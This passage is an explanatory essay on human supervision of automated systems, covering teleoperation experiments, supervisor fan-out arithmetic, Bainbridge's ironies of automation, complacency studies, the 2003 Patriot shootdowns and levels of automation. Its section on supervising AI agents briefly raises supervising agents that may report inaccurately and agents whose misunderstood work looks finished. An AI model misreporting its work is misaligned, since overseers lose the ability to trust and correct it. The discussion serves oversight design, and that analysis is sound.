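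They compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. The best was master/slave control with force feedback, in which the replica pushes back against the operator's hand when the real arm meets resistance. The others were master/slave control without force feedback, a joystick that set the arm's speed, and switches that each moved the arm in one direction. Operators were generally slower with each successive kind.

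| Task | Manual methods that supervisory control did not beat on time | Errors under supervisory control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a tool | Master/slave with force feedback | Only slightly fewer than with master/slave |
| Return a tool | Master/slave with force feedback | Fewer, except against force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Master/slave with force feedback | Fewer than with every manual method |
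| Sort blocks | Both kinds of master/slave | Fewer than with manual control |
| Operate a valve | None with one camera; the simpler methods with two | Far fewer |
| Shovel beads | Both kinds of master/slave | Fewer, except against master/slave |

The report concludes that supervisory control improved on every kind of manual control except master/slave control with force feedback. This is not quite accurate. Master/slave control without force feedback was still faster at sorting and shovelling, where the operator does not need to feel much, and supervisory control did better than even master/slave control with force feedback at operating the valve with one camera. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a conference paper by Brooks and Sheridan on the same experiments, adds that master/slave control with force feedback was only a little faster than supervisory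 control overall and led to more errors.

The program may be one reason for the poor result at sorting. After dropping each block in a bucket, the computer returned the arm to where it had picked that block up, although the next block was somewhere else. An operator moving the arm by hand could go straight to the next block.

Supervisory control removed some manual slips, but in the sorting task it also introduced a kind of error that could not occur under manual control. Operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer then carried the block to the wrong bucket.

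The experiments were small. Three people did four of the tasks, and only Brooks, who had built the system and had over 200 hours of practice, did the other two. For the nut and the valve, Brooks and Sheridan calculated supervisory times by adding the time a person took to put the hand in place to the fixed time the computer took to do the rest, instead of timing whole runs. This assumes that people place the hand just as quickly when a computer is about to take over. Shortcuts like this one cut the number of runs from 1,120 to 680. They did not report tests of statistical significance, so the small differences in the table deserve little weight.

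The timings also seem to leave out the time spent teaching the machine. For the tool tasks, the operator pressed a button to start an existing program. If a program takes ten minutes to write and saves 30 seconds per use, the operator has to use it 20 times to recover the time spent writing it. Sheridan and Verplank had predicted that supervisory control would overtake manual control as tasks became more complex, because the effort of programming would grow more slowly than the effort of doing the work by hand. SUPERMAN neither confirmed nor refuted this, partly because the order of the tasks by apparent complexity depended on which manual method Brooks and Sheridan used to rank them.

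On the other hand, the laboratory arm had no signal delay, which is the best case for manual control. Brooks and Sheridan had meant to test delays but ran out of time. They expected a delay to make supervisory control look better, which seems right for the absolute tasks. In the relative tasks the operator still has to place the hand on the nut manually, so a delay would slow that step under either kind of control.

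People with only three hours of training gained more from supervisory control than practised operators did. This is encouraging for anyone staffing such a system, but it also means a study of beginners would overstate the benefit to experts.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor who does not have to guide every movement can look after more than one machine. Robotics researchers estimate the number, which they call fan-out, from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

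number of machines = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each machine runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one supervisor can handle (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10 machines. The supervisor spends a minute on each in turn, and the first needs help again just as the tenth goes back to work.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two machines need help at the same time. If all ten needed help at once, the last would wait 9 minutes. This would happen only once if the times never varied, because helping the machines one after another would space out their next stops by a minute each. Queues keep forming when the times vary, for example because one machine gets stuck early and another needs three minutes of help instead of one.

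The figures below are rough estimates of the loss, based on standard queueing theory. They assume that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute.

| Machines | Average wait for help | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Machines working at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 48% | 4.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 minute | 64% | 5.7 |
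| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 83% | 7.5 |

With ten machines, each request waits two minutes on average, even though the supervisor has nothing to do 17% of the time. Keeping the average wait to a minute would mean assigning the supervisor seven machines. Whether that is necessary depends on what a machine does while it waits, since a robot arm can usually stop and hold still but an aircraft cannot.

The result is also sensitive to interaction time. A supervisor who turns to a machine after nine minutes elsewhere has to work out what it has been doing. If that adds a minute to each visit, the maximum drops from 10 machines to (9 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.5, or 5 whole machines.

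### Supervising AI agents

AI agents fit the two-loop model quite well. A coding agent edits a program, runs a test, reads the error message and edits again without a person stepping in. The person states a goal, looks at the result and decides what to do next. There is no long signal delay, but the person's attention is scarce enough to have the same effect as one.

Supervisors may now have far more machines to direct than early researchers had to consider. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. At ten agents per person, this would require 3,000 people supervising without a break. If 300 people supervised them instead, each would have 100 agents. If each visit took 5 minutes, an agent would have to run for 495 minutes, or more than eight hours, between visits.

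OpenAI's experience suggests that this is difficult. It reported, also in September 2026, that over half of its successful 4–8 hour agent tasks had needed human intervention. The figure is for different agents from Anthropic's, covers only successful tasks, and does not show how often or for how long people intervened in each.

Even so, it allows a rough calculation. Suppose a task keeps an agent running for six hours, exactly half of all tasks need one intervention, and an intervention takes 15 minutes. Each task then needs an average of 7.5 minutes of help. The formula gives (360 + 7.5) ÷ 7.5 = 49 agents per person, so about 600 people could supervise 30,000 agents.

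But intervening is only one of the five roles. If someone also spends half an hour on each task writing the instructions and checking the result, the total rises to 37.5 minutes per task. Each person could then supervise only about 11 agents, and the same 30,000 agents would need roughly 2,800 people. On these assumptions, eliminating interventions would save less human time than making the agents' work quicker to specify and check.

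Organisations can reduce the load by having some agents supervise others. But this adds another loop, because the person now has to judge whether the supervising agents are reporting accurately, and may see even less of the work. Anthropic's count alone does not show how many people or supervising agents were involved.

The formula has a more serious weakness when applied to agents, because it assumes that a machine either works acceptably or makes it obvious that it needs help. SUPERMAN could signal the problems its programmers had anticipated, because a jammed joint, for example, produces a force that a sensor can measure. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may work for hours and produce something that looks finished. Its real neglect time ends when the misunderstanding begins to do damage, and the supervisor may not find out when that was. Complacency makes this worse, since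 people have less reason to check after long stretches of good work.

Agents also weaken the predictability rule. Sheridan could say that engineers automated what they understood because a program like the one for the nut required someone to write down every step. Nobody writes down the steps for an agent fixing an unfamiliar software fault. Developers can now hand over work that they can't predict or don't understand in detail, so an unpredictable task no longer necessarily stays with a person.

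### Which functions should the machine have?

The most important criticism of supervisory control is that it describes the person's role but does not specify which functions to automate. Its proponents conceded much of this early on. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that researchers knew little about how best to allocate functions to people and computers, and concluded that no single or simple model of supervisory control was appropriate at that time. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists his six supervisory functions and then admits that it is still difficult to understand the proper human role in each context.

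The predictability rule only partly fills the gap, even for machines that follow written programs, because it identifies only the work that a machine could do. Carrying a block to a bucket in a known position is entirely predictable, so under the rule the computer should do it. Yet people using either kind of master/slave control sorted the blocks faster, though they made more errors. A designer has to decide whether speed or accuracy matters more in that job, and neither the rule nor the five roles help with that decision.

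The supervisory control model leaves open much of how a task is divided between person and computer. In SUPERMAN, the person finds the nut and the computer detects when it is free. A designer could add a camera so that the computer finds the nut as well, or could make the computer stop after every half-turn until the person tells it to continue. All three versions count as supervisory control, because each has an inner loop and an outer loop, and in each the person plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. However, the first leaves the person some skilled work, the second leaves almost none, and the third would probably be extremely frustrating to use.

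## Why watching a machine is hard

In all three versions, somebody still has to watch the arm and take over when it goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at both jobs. She wrote mainly about process control, the running of continuous operations such as chemical plants and power stations. Fitts and his colleagues had already suspected in 1951 that people were bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge explained why the problem could grow as the machines improved.

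### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them, but ends up with leftover allocation, in which operators do the tasks the designer could not automate. She then asks what abilities those tasks require, and what happens to those abilities once the machine does everything else.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim | Support that Bainbridge gives |
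| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them | Empirical | None |
| Operators keep whatever designers could not automate | Follows from the design method | None needed |
| Taking over requires skill with the controls, which fades without use | Empirical | Studies in which experienced operators changed a process smoothly, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target |
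| Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge that people gain and keep by using it | Empirical | General points about memory |
| Quick decisions require an up-to-date picture of the process | Empirical | Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant |
| Nobody can watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour | Empirical | Norman Mackworth's 1950 experiments on vigilance |
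| Nobody can check, as it happens, a computer that decides faster and better | Mostly logical | Reasoning alone |

Some of this support is thin. The studies of control skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but did not follow experienced operators through years of monitoring to see whether their skills declined. Bainbridge inferred that they would. Her inference is plausible, but she gave no figure for how quickly the decline would happen, which anyone planning a training schedule needs to know.

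Suppose a computer adjusts a chemical reactor every second, using 40 measurements. No operator can repeat its calculations in time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has poor grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible, though it seems impossible only where checking a result is about as hard as producing it. SUPERMAN's operator, for example, could see whether a nut had come off without following the arm's calculations.

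Automatic control can also hide a failure until it is serious. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller compensates by opening a valve further. The temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open, then starts to climb. An operator who takes over then must manage a process that is already hard to control, with little recent practice and no feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

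She thought some processes did not need a person standing by, and recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. People can handle failures that leave several minutes to think, but a failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures between these two speeds, operators might gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.

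### Steady machines and inattentive people

Bainbridge also claimed that operators do not effectively monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence of how this affects performance. Their two experiments tested a total of 40 people on a flight simulation run on a personal computer.

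*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults each kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four meters for malfunctions. The computer corrected most malfunctions, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions.

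For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. After 100 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the remaining 20 minutes.

People with the changeable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the steady computer caught far fewer. The difference was statistically significant from the second block onwards. A substantial gap also appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 article.

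The gap was large enough to affect how well the person and computer did together. The changeable computer caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions per block and left 4.5 for the person. If the person caught 80% of those, the two together caught about 15.1. Someone working with the steady computer, which caught 14, would have had to catch more than half of the malfunctions it missed to match that total.

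However, when the participants in the 1993 article had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Their monitoring got worse when other tasks competed for their attention. Mackworth studied a different problem, in which people have nothing else to do and almost nothing happens. In the 1992 experiment, even the better computer missed something every five minutes on average, far more often than most real equipment does. The participants also had only ten minutes of practice, so the effect may be a different size in a control room.

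### Is less checking always complacency?

Whether someone is complacent depends on how often the machine makes mistakes, so a person who checks very little may still be checking enough if the machine is rarely wrong. This matters for people who supervise AI agents, which may ask for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Suppose reading a request takes one minute and one request in 1,000 is harmful. If the harm takes five hours to repair, reading the request saves at most 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than the minute spent reading it. If the harm is instead the loss of a database that would take 2,000 hours to rebuild, reading the request saves up to 120 minutes on average. A user who approves 95% of requests unread could be supervising well, provided the other 5% are the dangerous ones.

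A count of unread approvals does not show whether users are careless or are choosing well which actions to check. If users approved more actions unread as they gained experience, but also interrupted the agent more often, this would suggest that they had moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. It would not prove it, because experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. A better measure would be the share of harmful actions that people stop, which an organisation could estimate by planting harmless test errors.

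The complacency experiments give some reason to doubt that people choose well what to look at. In the 1992 experiment, people whose steady computer missed seven malfunctions per block had much more reason to look than people whose steady computer missed two, but were no better at catching the misses. When the computer stopped catching anything, people used to a steady one improved, but still did worse than people who were not. If they had been choosing sensibly, they would have closed that gap fairly quickly.

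In the participants' defence, the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so they were partly following instructions when they neglected the meters. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed moderate differences. A machine whose reliability keeps changing warrants more checking than a steady one, because its past performance is a poorer guide to what it will do next. Even so, selective checking works only if people can tell which actions are dangerous. They can easily see the danger in a request to delete a database, but they may miss it in a one-line change to a settings file.

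### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Experiments on complacency last hours, but a skill may take months or years to fade. In a second experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten, and then take it back. People did not perform significantly worse afterwards. This is reassuring about short breaks, but only six people did each task, and Bainbridge was worried about much longer breaks.

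There is more evidence that people fail to gain skills when a machine helps them. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026), a position paper on education, cites a field experiment in which unrestricted AI access improved students' performance in mathematics while they had it, but worsened it shortly afterwards, when they worked without it. A tutor with safeguards that drew on teachers' advice largely avoided the loss. The paper also cites a preprint in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI help were, on average, weaker at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, which are the skills a person would need to supervise a coding agent.

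Trifonov and Levit warn against treating all such results as deterioration, because a student who never learned to write a proof has not lost the ability. Their examples therefore relate mainly to another of Bainbridge's worries, that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

To show that experts lose skill by using a machine, researchers have to measure how well they work without it, before and after a period of use. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system and then finds that its doctors detect fewer abnormalities than before when they work without it. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may be using the AI for particular kinds of patients, which changes the mix of patients they examine without it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the AI to some doctors at random,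 then testing all the doctors on the same cases without it.

### One minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how systems like this turned air defence operators into supervisors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

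The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Following their rules for self-defence, they fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

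The Patriot crew's job came close to Bainbridge's impossible task, because they had little evidence for judging whether the computer had classified the object correctly. The missing reply was not independent evidence, because the computer already treated it as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area because their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

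The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It taught them to recognise generic threats but did not concentrate on those specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, though waiting would have been much riskier if the Tornado had really been a missile.

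Hawley and colleagues report that American investigators criticised Patriot training that emphasised "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Drills resemble the practised responses that Bainbridge suggested for failures too fast for careful thought. But she added the condition that the people designing the practice must understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. The Patriot drills did not adequately cover cases where the computer was wrong.

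The crews' trust is easier to understand given how rarely Patriot shot down friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, so most crews would never have seen this happen. But those two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is wrong when it identifies a target, and can learn little about that from long experience of uneventful flights.

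After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give people a chance to check a target before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the battery was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile hit the F/A-18.

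John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, so he has some stake in this account. But the official inquiries agree with him that the Army trained crews to trust the system too much. They attribute the losses to other causes as well as supervision. The British board named eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes. The Defense Science Board blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between air defence systems.

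An Army general described the crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the Tornado case, however, the crew noticed the symbol, questioned it and followed their instructions. Being more alert might not have helped them much without independent information or training in when to doubt the computer.

### What the remedies cost

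Bainbridge thought that only automatic alarms could watch reliably for rare events, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary. The case for alarms is strong where a sensor can recognise the fault, but it may not hold if there are many false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the alarm always detects it but also sounds falsely once every 100 hours. Operators will hear 11 alarms in 1,000 hours, ten of them false. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, say that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, often because designers did not consider how rare the real event was. A less sensitive alarm sounds falsely less often but may miss real faults.

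Better displays could help people notice problems that automatic control hides. In the clogged-pipe example, showing the valve position beside the temperature would reveal how far the controller had moved the valve to keep the temperature steady. But operators may not watch such a display if the machine seldom fails, and those who rely on it will struggle if it goes blank in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore favoured a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel. Her case for better displays rests mostly on reasoning. She also raised the concern that a display that makes everything obvious may teach operators less about the process, because people tend to remember information they have had to think about.

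A display that explains each of the computer's decisions can also make the computer less efficient. If operators must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to work at their pace and use methods they can understand. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's. Someone who reads every line an AI agent writes could have the same problem.

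Regular manual work is the most direct way to keep a skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. But people then do some work that the machine does better. If a machine makes errors in 1% of cases and a person in 3%, doing a tenth of the work by hand raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.2%. That increase may be acceptable in a factory, but it is harder to justify in a hospital, where the extra errors affect patients. Bainbridge's evidence also does not show how quickly skills fade, so it is unclear how much practice is enough. Machines can also hand tasks back to people as conditions change, which requires rules for when to do it.

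The complacency results suggest that making a machine fail more often on purpose could keep operators checking it, but Bainbridge rejected this because they would stop trusting the machine. Harmless test faults, which the system reveals as tests straight afterwards, might keep operators checking with less loss of trust.

Training is the broadest remedy because it can cover the controls, diagnosis and the machine's known weaknesses, but it cannot fully prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore thought instructors should teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, feedback after each one, and enough time to develop expertise. Much of their evidence comes from research on expert performance in general, including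 sport, so it is stronger evidence that practice builds skill than that any particular training programme works for supervisors.

Good training is also expensive, which is hard to justify when the machine seldom fails. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews how to question the computer's classifications, but according to Hawley, the training did not get much longer and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

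## Stages and levels of automation

The Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are at levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Researchers later used the scale and the stages model to predict that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails.

### Ten ways to share a decision

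Sheridan and Verplank devised the scale in a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles used to search for, recover and handle objects. The scale describes how one person and one computer share a single decision. The table paraphrases the wording most later researchers use and applies it to two aircraft on converging paths.

| Level | What the computer does | Example for an air traffic controller |
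| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a solution alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows every turn, climb or descent that would keep the aircraft apart |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes turning the first aircraft left |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the instruction when the controller presses a button |
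| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the instruction after 15 seconds unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the instruction and reports that it has done so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The controller has to look up what it sent |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the instructions it rates as important |
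| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It separates the aircraft without involving the controller |

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 could matter far more than the step from 8 to 9, because if a controller is busy with another aircraft and doesn't respond, the system withholds the instruction at level 5 but issues it at level 6.

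### Scoring four stages separately

The scale suits decisions better than other kinds of work. A radar that tracks aircraft automatically helps the controller a great deal, but it has no obvious place on the scale because it gives the controller no options to choose from and no actions to approve. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave each of their four stages its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

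An aid that warns air traffic controllers about conflicts might project the path of every aircraft ten minutes ahead and highlight any pair that would pass too close together.

| Stage | What the aid does | What the controller does | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Collects radar positions and flight plans | Asks pilots for anything missing | High |
| Analysing it | Projects the paths and highlights conflicts | Judges whether a warning is genuine | High |
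| Deciding | Nothing | Chooses which aircraft to move, and how | Manual |
| Acting | Nothing | Radios the instruction to the pilot | Manual |

A single score for the whole aid would hide the drop between the second row and the third. The profile also shows that if the manufacturer added a recommended manoeuvre, only the third row would change. That addition may be harder than it looks because, as Save (2014) points out, predicting the risk of a conflict is not the same as identifying the best way to resolve it. The prediction depends mainly on positions, speeds and flight plans. The best solution may also depend on which pilot has been slow to respond, or on where the manoeuvre would cause the next conflict.

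### Working through the design procedure

Under the model's procedure for choosing levels, the designer picks a stage, proposes a level for it and considers how that level would affect the person. *Designing automation for human use* (2010), an article by Parasuraman first printed in 2000, lists workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as the four things to check. Suppose the designer of the conflict aid is considering level 4 for the deciding stage, at which the aid would recommend one manoeuvre. The figures in this example are invented.

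1. Finding a safe manoeuvre takes a controller 40 seconds, and checking a recommended one takes 15. With six conflicts an hour, the recommendation saves two and a half minutes of work. If controllers find their own solution anyway and then compare the two, it adds a minute and a half.
2. Controllers who only accept or reject manoeuvres may know less about the surrounding traffic when the next conflict arises.
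3. Controllers may become complacent if nearly every recommendation is sound, which the designer can test by planting bad ones in a simulator.
4. Controllers who rarely resolve conflicts unaided may become slower at it, so the designer has to include practice or accept the loss.

If the proposal passes these checks, the designer considers secondary criteria, such as the machine's reliability, the consequences of its errors and how easily it fits with other systems. Suppose the aid recommends an unsafe manoeuvre in one conflict out of 200, while unaided controllers choose one in 500. The aid is less reliable than the controllers, but it could still help. If they catch 80% of its bad recommendations, only one conflict in 1,000 ends in an unsafe manoeuvre. If they catch half, the figure is one in 400, which is worse than having no recommendation. The break-even point is 60%, so the case for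 level 4 depends heavily on the complacency check.

A designer who doubts that controllers would catch 60% can repeat the evaluation with a different proposal. At level 3, the automation would show three manoeuvres and the controller would choose. Or the designer could keep the decision stage manual and improve the analysis, for example by shading the headings that other aircraft block.

The procedure puts the questions in a sensible order but gives the designer no way to weigh the answers, such as how much awareness to give up for two and a half minutes of an hour's work. It also requires evidence about how people perform at each level, which designers often lack. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 warning that methods for allocating functions would need large quantities of human performance data, calibrated to each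 new design, and that such data would probably never exist. A general law would reduce the need for such data. If more automation reliably helped routine work and harmed recovery, a designer could at least predict the direction of both effects without an experiment.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call this prediction the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. They test it using the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

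Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested students on a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. The students worked at five levels of automation and had to do the task by hand when the automation sometimes failed.

A later analysis expressed the results as rank correlations. Five designs give ten pairs to compare. The correlation is +1 if the more automated design does better in all ten pairs, and zero if automation makes no difference. If the more automated design does better in seven pairs and worse in three, the correlation is (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = +0.4. For the telerobot, the degree of automation correlated at +0.32 with routine performance and −0.41 with performance after a breakdown. Workload (−0.78) and situation awareness (−0.63) both fell as automation increased. This is the predicted pattern, although the gain in routine performance was modest.

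The correlations come from a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
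| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit for routine work is well supported. The harm to recovery is less certain than the paper's phrase "fairly conclusively confirm" suggests. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible when researchers have a firm prediction in advance, but the more usual two-tailed test would double the p-values, and then only routine performance would pass the conventional threshold of 0.05.

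However, the method may have hidden some real effects. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the designs within each experiment and treated any two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. In a small experiment, a fairly large difference could count as a tie.

Onnasch and colleagues' most useful finding for designers, if it is right, is that the harm begins when automation helps to choose the action. Six experiments compared automation of this kind with automation that only gathered or analysed information. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. For the conflict aid, this would mean that the harm begins when it recommends a manoeuvre.

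The −0.90 figure deserves caution, however. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the research group of two of the meta-analysis's authors. Onnasch and colleagues also found this boundary after the fact, by searching the data for something that separated the stronger results from the weaker ones. The boundary is a good hypothesis for the next experiment, but two studies are not enough to support a design rule.

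The meta-analysis weakened an earlier recommendation that designers should choose a medium level of automation to get most of the benefit without the harm. It found no degree of automation below which adding more was harmless.

### Operators in a nuclear control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four, which used professionals or military personnel, and found no consistent pattern. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved for airline pilots in a full simulator but got worse for military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. It did not change for air traffic controllers, or for military personnel working through futuristic scenarios.

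They also reported early results from their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. The operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation for carrying out written procedures. Neither routine performance nor workload changed significantly with the level. Situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and the effect was large.

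In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, and again did not find the trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference, but denied that this properly tested the prediction.

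This objection has some merit, at least for the early results. Jamieson and Skraaning's table gives no figure for how the nuclear operators performed after a breakdown. The lumberjack effect is mainly a claim about breakdowns, so an experiment that does not measure recovery cannot refute it. Of the four earlier experiments with non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers reported a figure for recovery, which showed no effect. The critics are therefore right that no study has demonstrated the trade-off in complex work, but they have not shown that it is absent.

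Experience might explain why awareness improved, which the missing measurement does not. A student with a few hours' training learns about the task mainly by doing it, and loses that source of understanding when a machine takes over. A licensed operator already knows how the plant behaves and what each step of a procedure is for, so when a computer carries out the steps, the operator may have more attention left for the plant as a whole. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the trade-off, but their data included so few experts that they could easily have missed an effect.

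Better displays are another possible explanation, since operators can follow a machine more easily if it shows what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits from such displays when the automation controlled individual components. But they did not find these benefits in a third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures, as it did in their comparison of four levels. Displays are therefore a less likely explanation than experience.

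Chance is another possible explanation, because licensed operators are scarce and simulator studies tend to be small. It could explain why a study found no effect on performance or workload, but it explains a large effect in the wrong direction less convincingly. An experiment could settle the matter by giving experts different degrees of automation, making the automation fail without warning, and timing how long they took to bring the plant under control.

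For now, the prediction seems a reasonable guide for simple tasks and for people new to the work. Control-room designers should treat it as a risk to test for, because it is unclear whether the effect on awareness is positive or negative.

### What a level leaves out

Critics doubt that "more automation" has the definite meaning the experiments rely on, and the table of ten levels gives them good reason to. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer options; from 5 to 6, the rule for consent changes; and from 7 upwards, the person mainly receives less information. A designer may want to vary these separately. For example, a system could act without approval but still explain its actions fully. The scale also rests on the assumption that the person loses control as the machine gains it, which Ben Shneiderman disputes with his two-dimensional framework.

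Scoring the stages separately removes some of this confusion but creates a new problem, which Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge. One conflict aid might do all of the analysis and offer no advice, while another does half of the analysis and offers a tentative recommendation. The first has the higher level, but the second reaches the later stage. Deciding which is more automated requires judging how much analysis is worth one recommendation. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair, so the meta-analysis didn't have to make this judgment, but a designer comparing two real products may have to.

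A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, says that several airlines first defined a simple ladder of levels for their pilots. They later abandoned it because pilots choose the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle independently and in different combinations. In the landing example, a pilot who works the throttles while the autopilot steers does not fit any single level.

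A second complaint is that people do not work through the four stages in order. An experienced controller may think of a manoeuvre first and then look for traffic that would rule it out, so the decision guides the search for information. A defender can reply that the stages classify what the machine does and need not describe the order of the controller's thoughts. This reply is adequate for the conflict aid, whose functions are easy to sort by stage. It is less convincing when the stages are used to make predictions, because the explanation of the lumberjack effect depends on what happens in the person's head when a machine takes over a stage.

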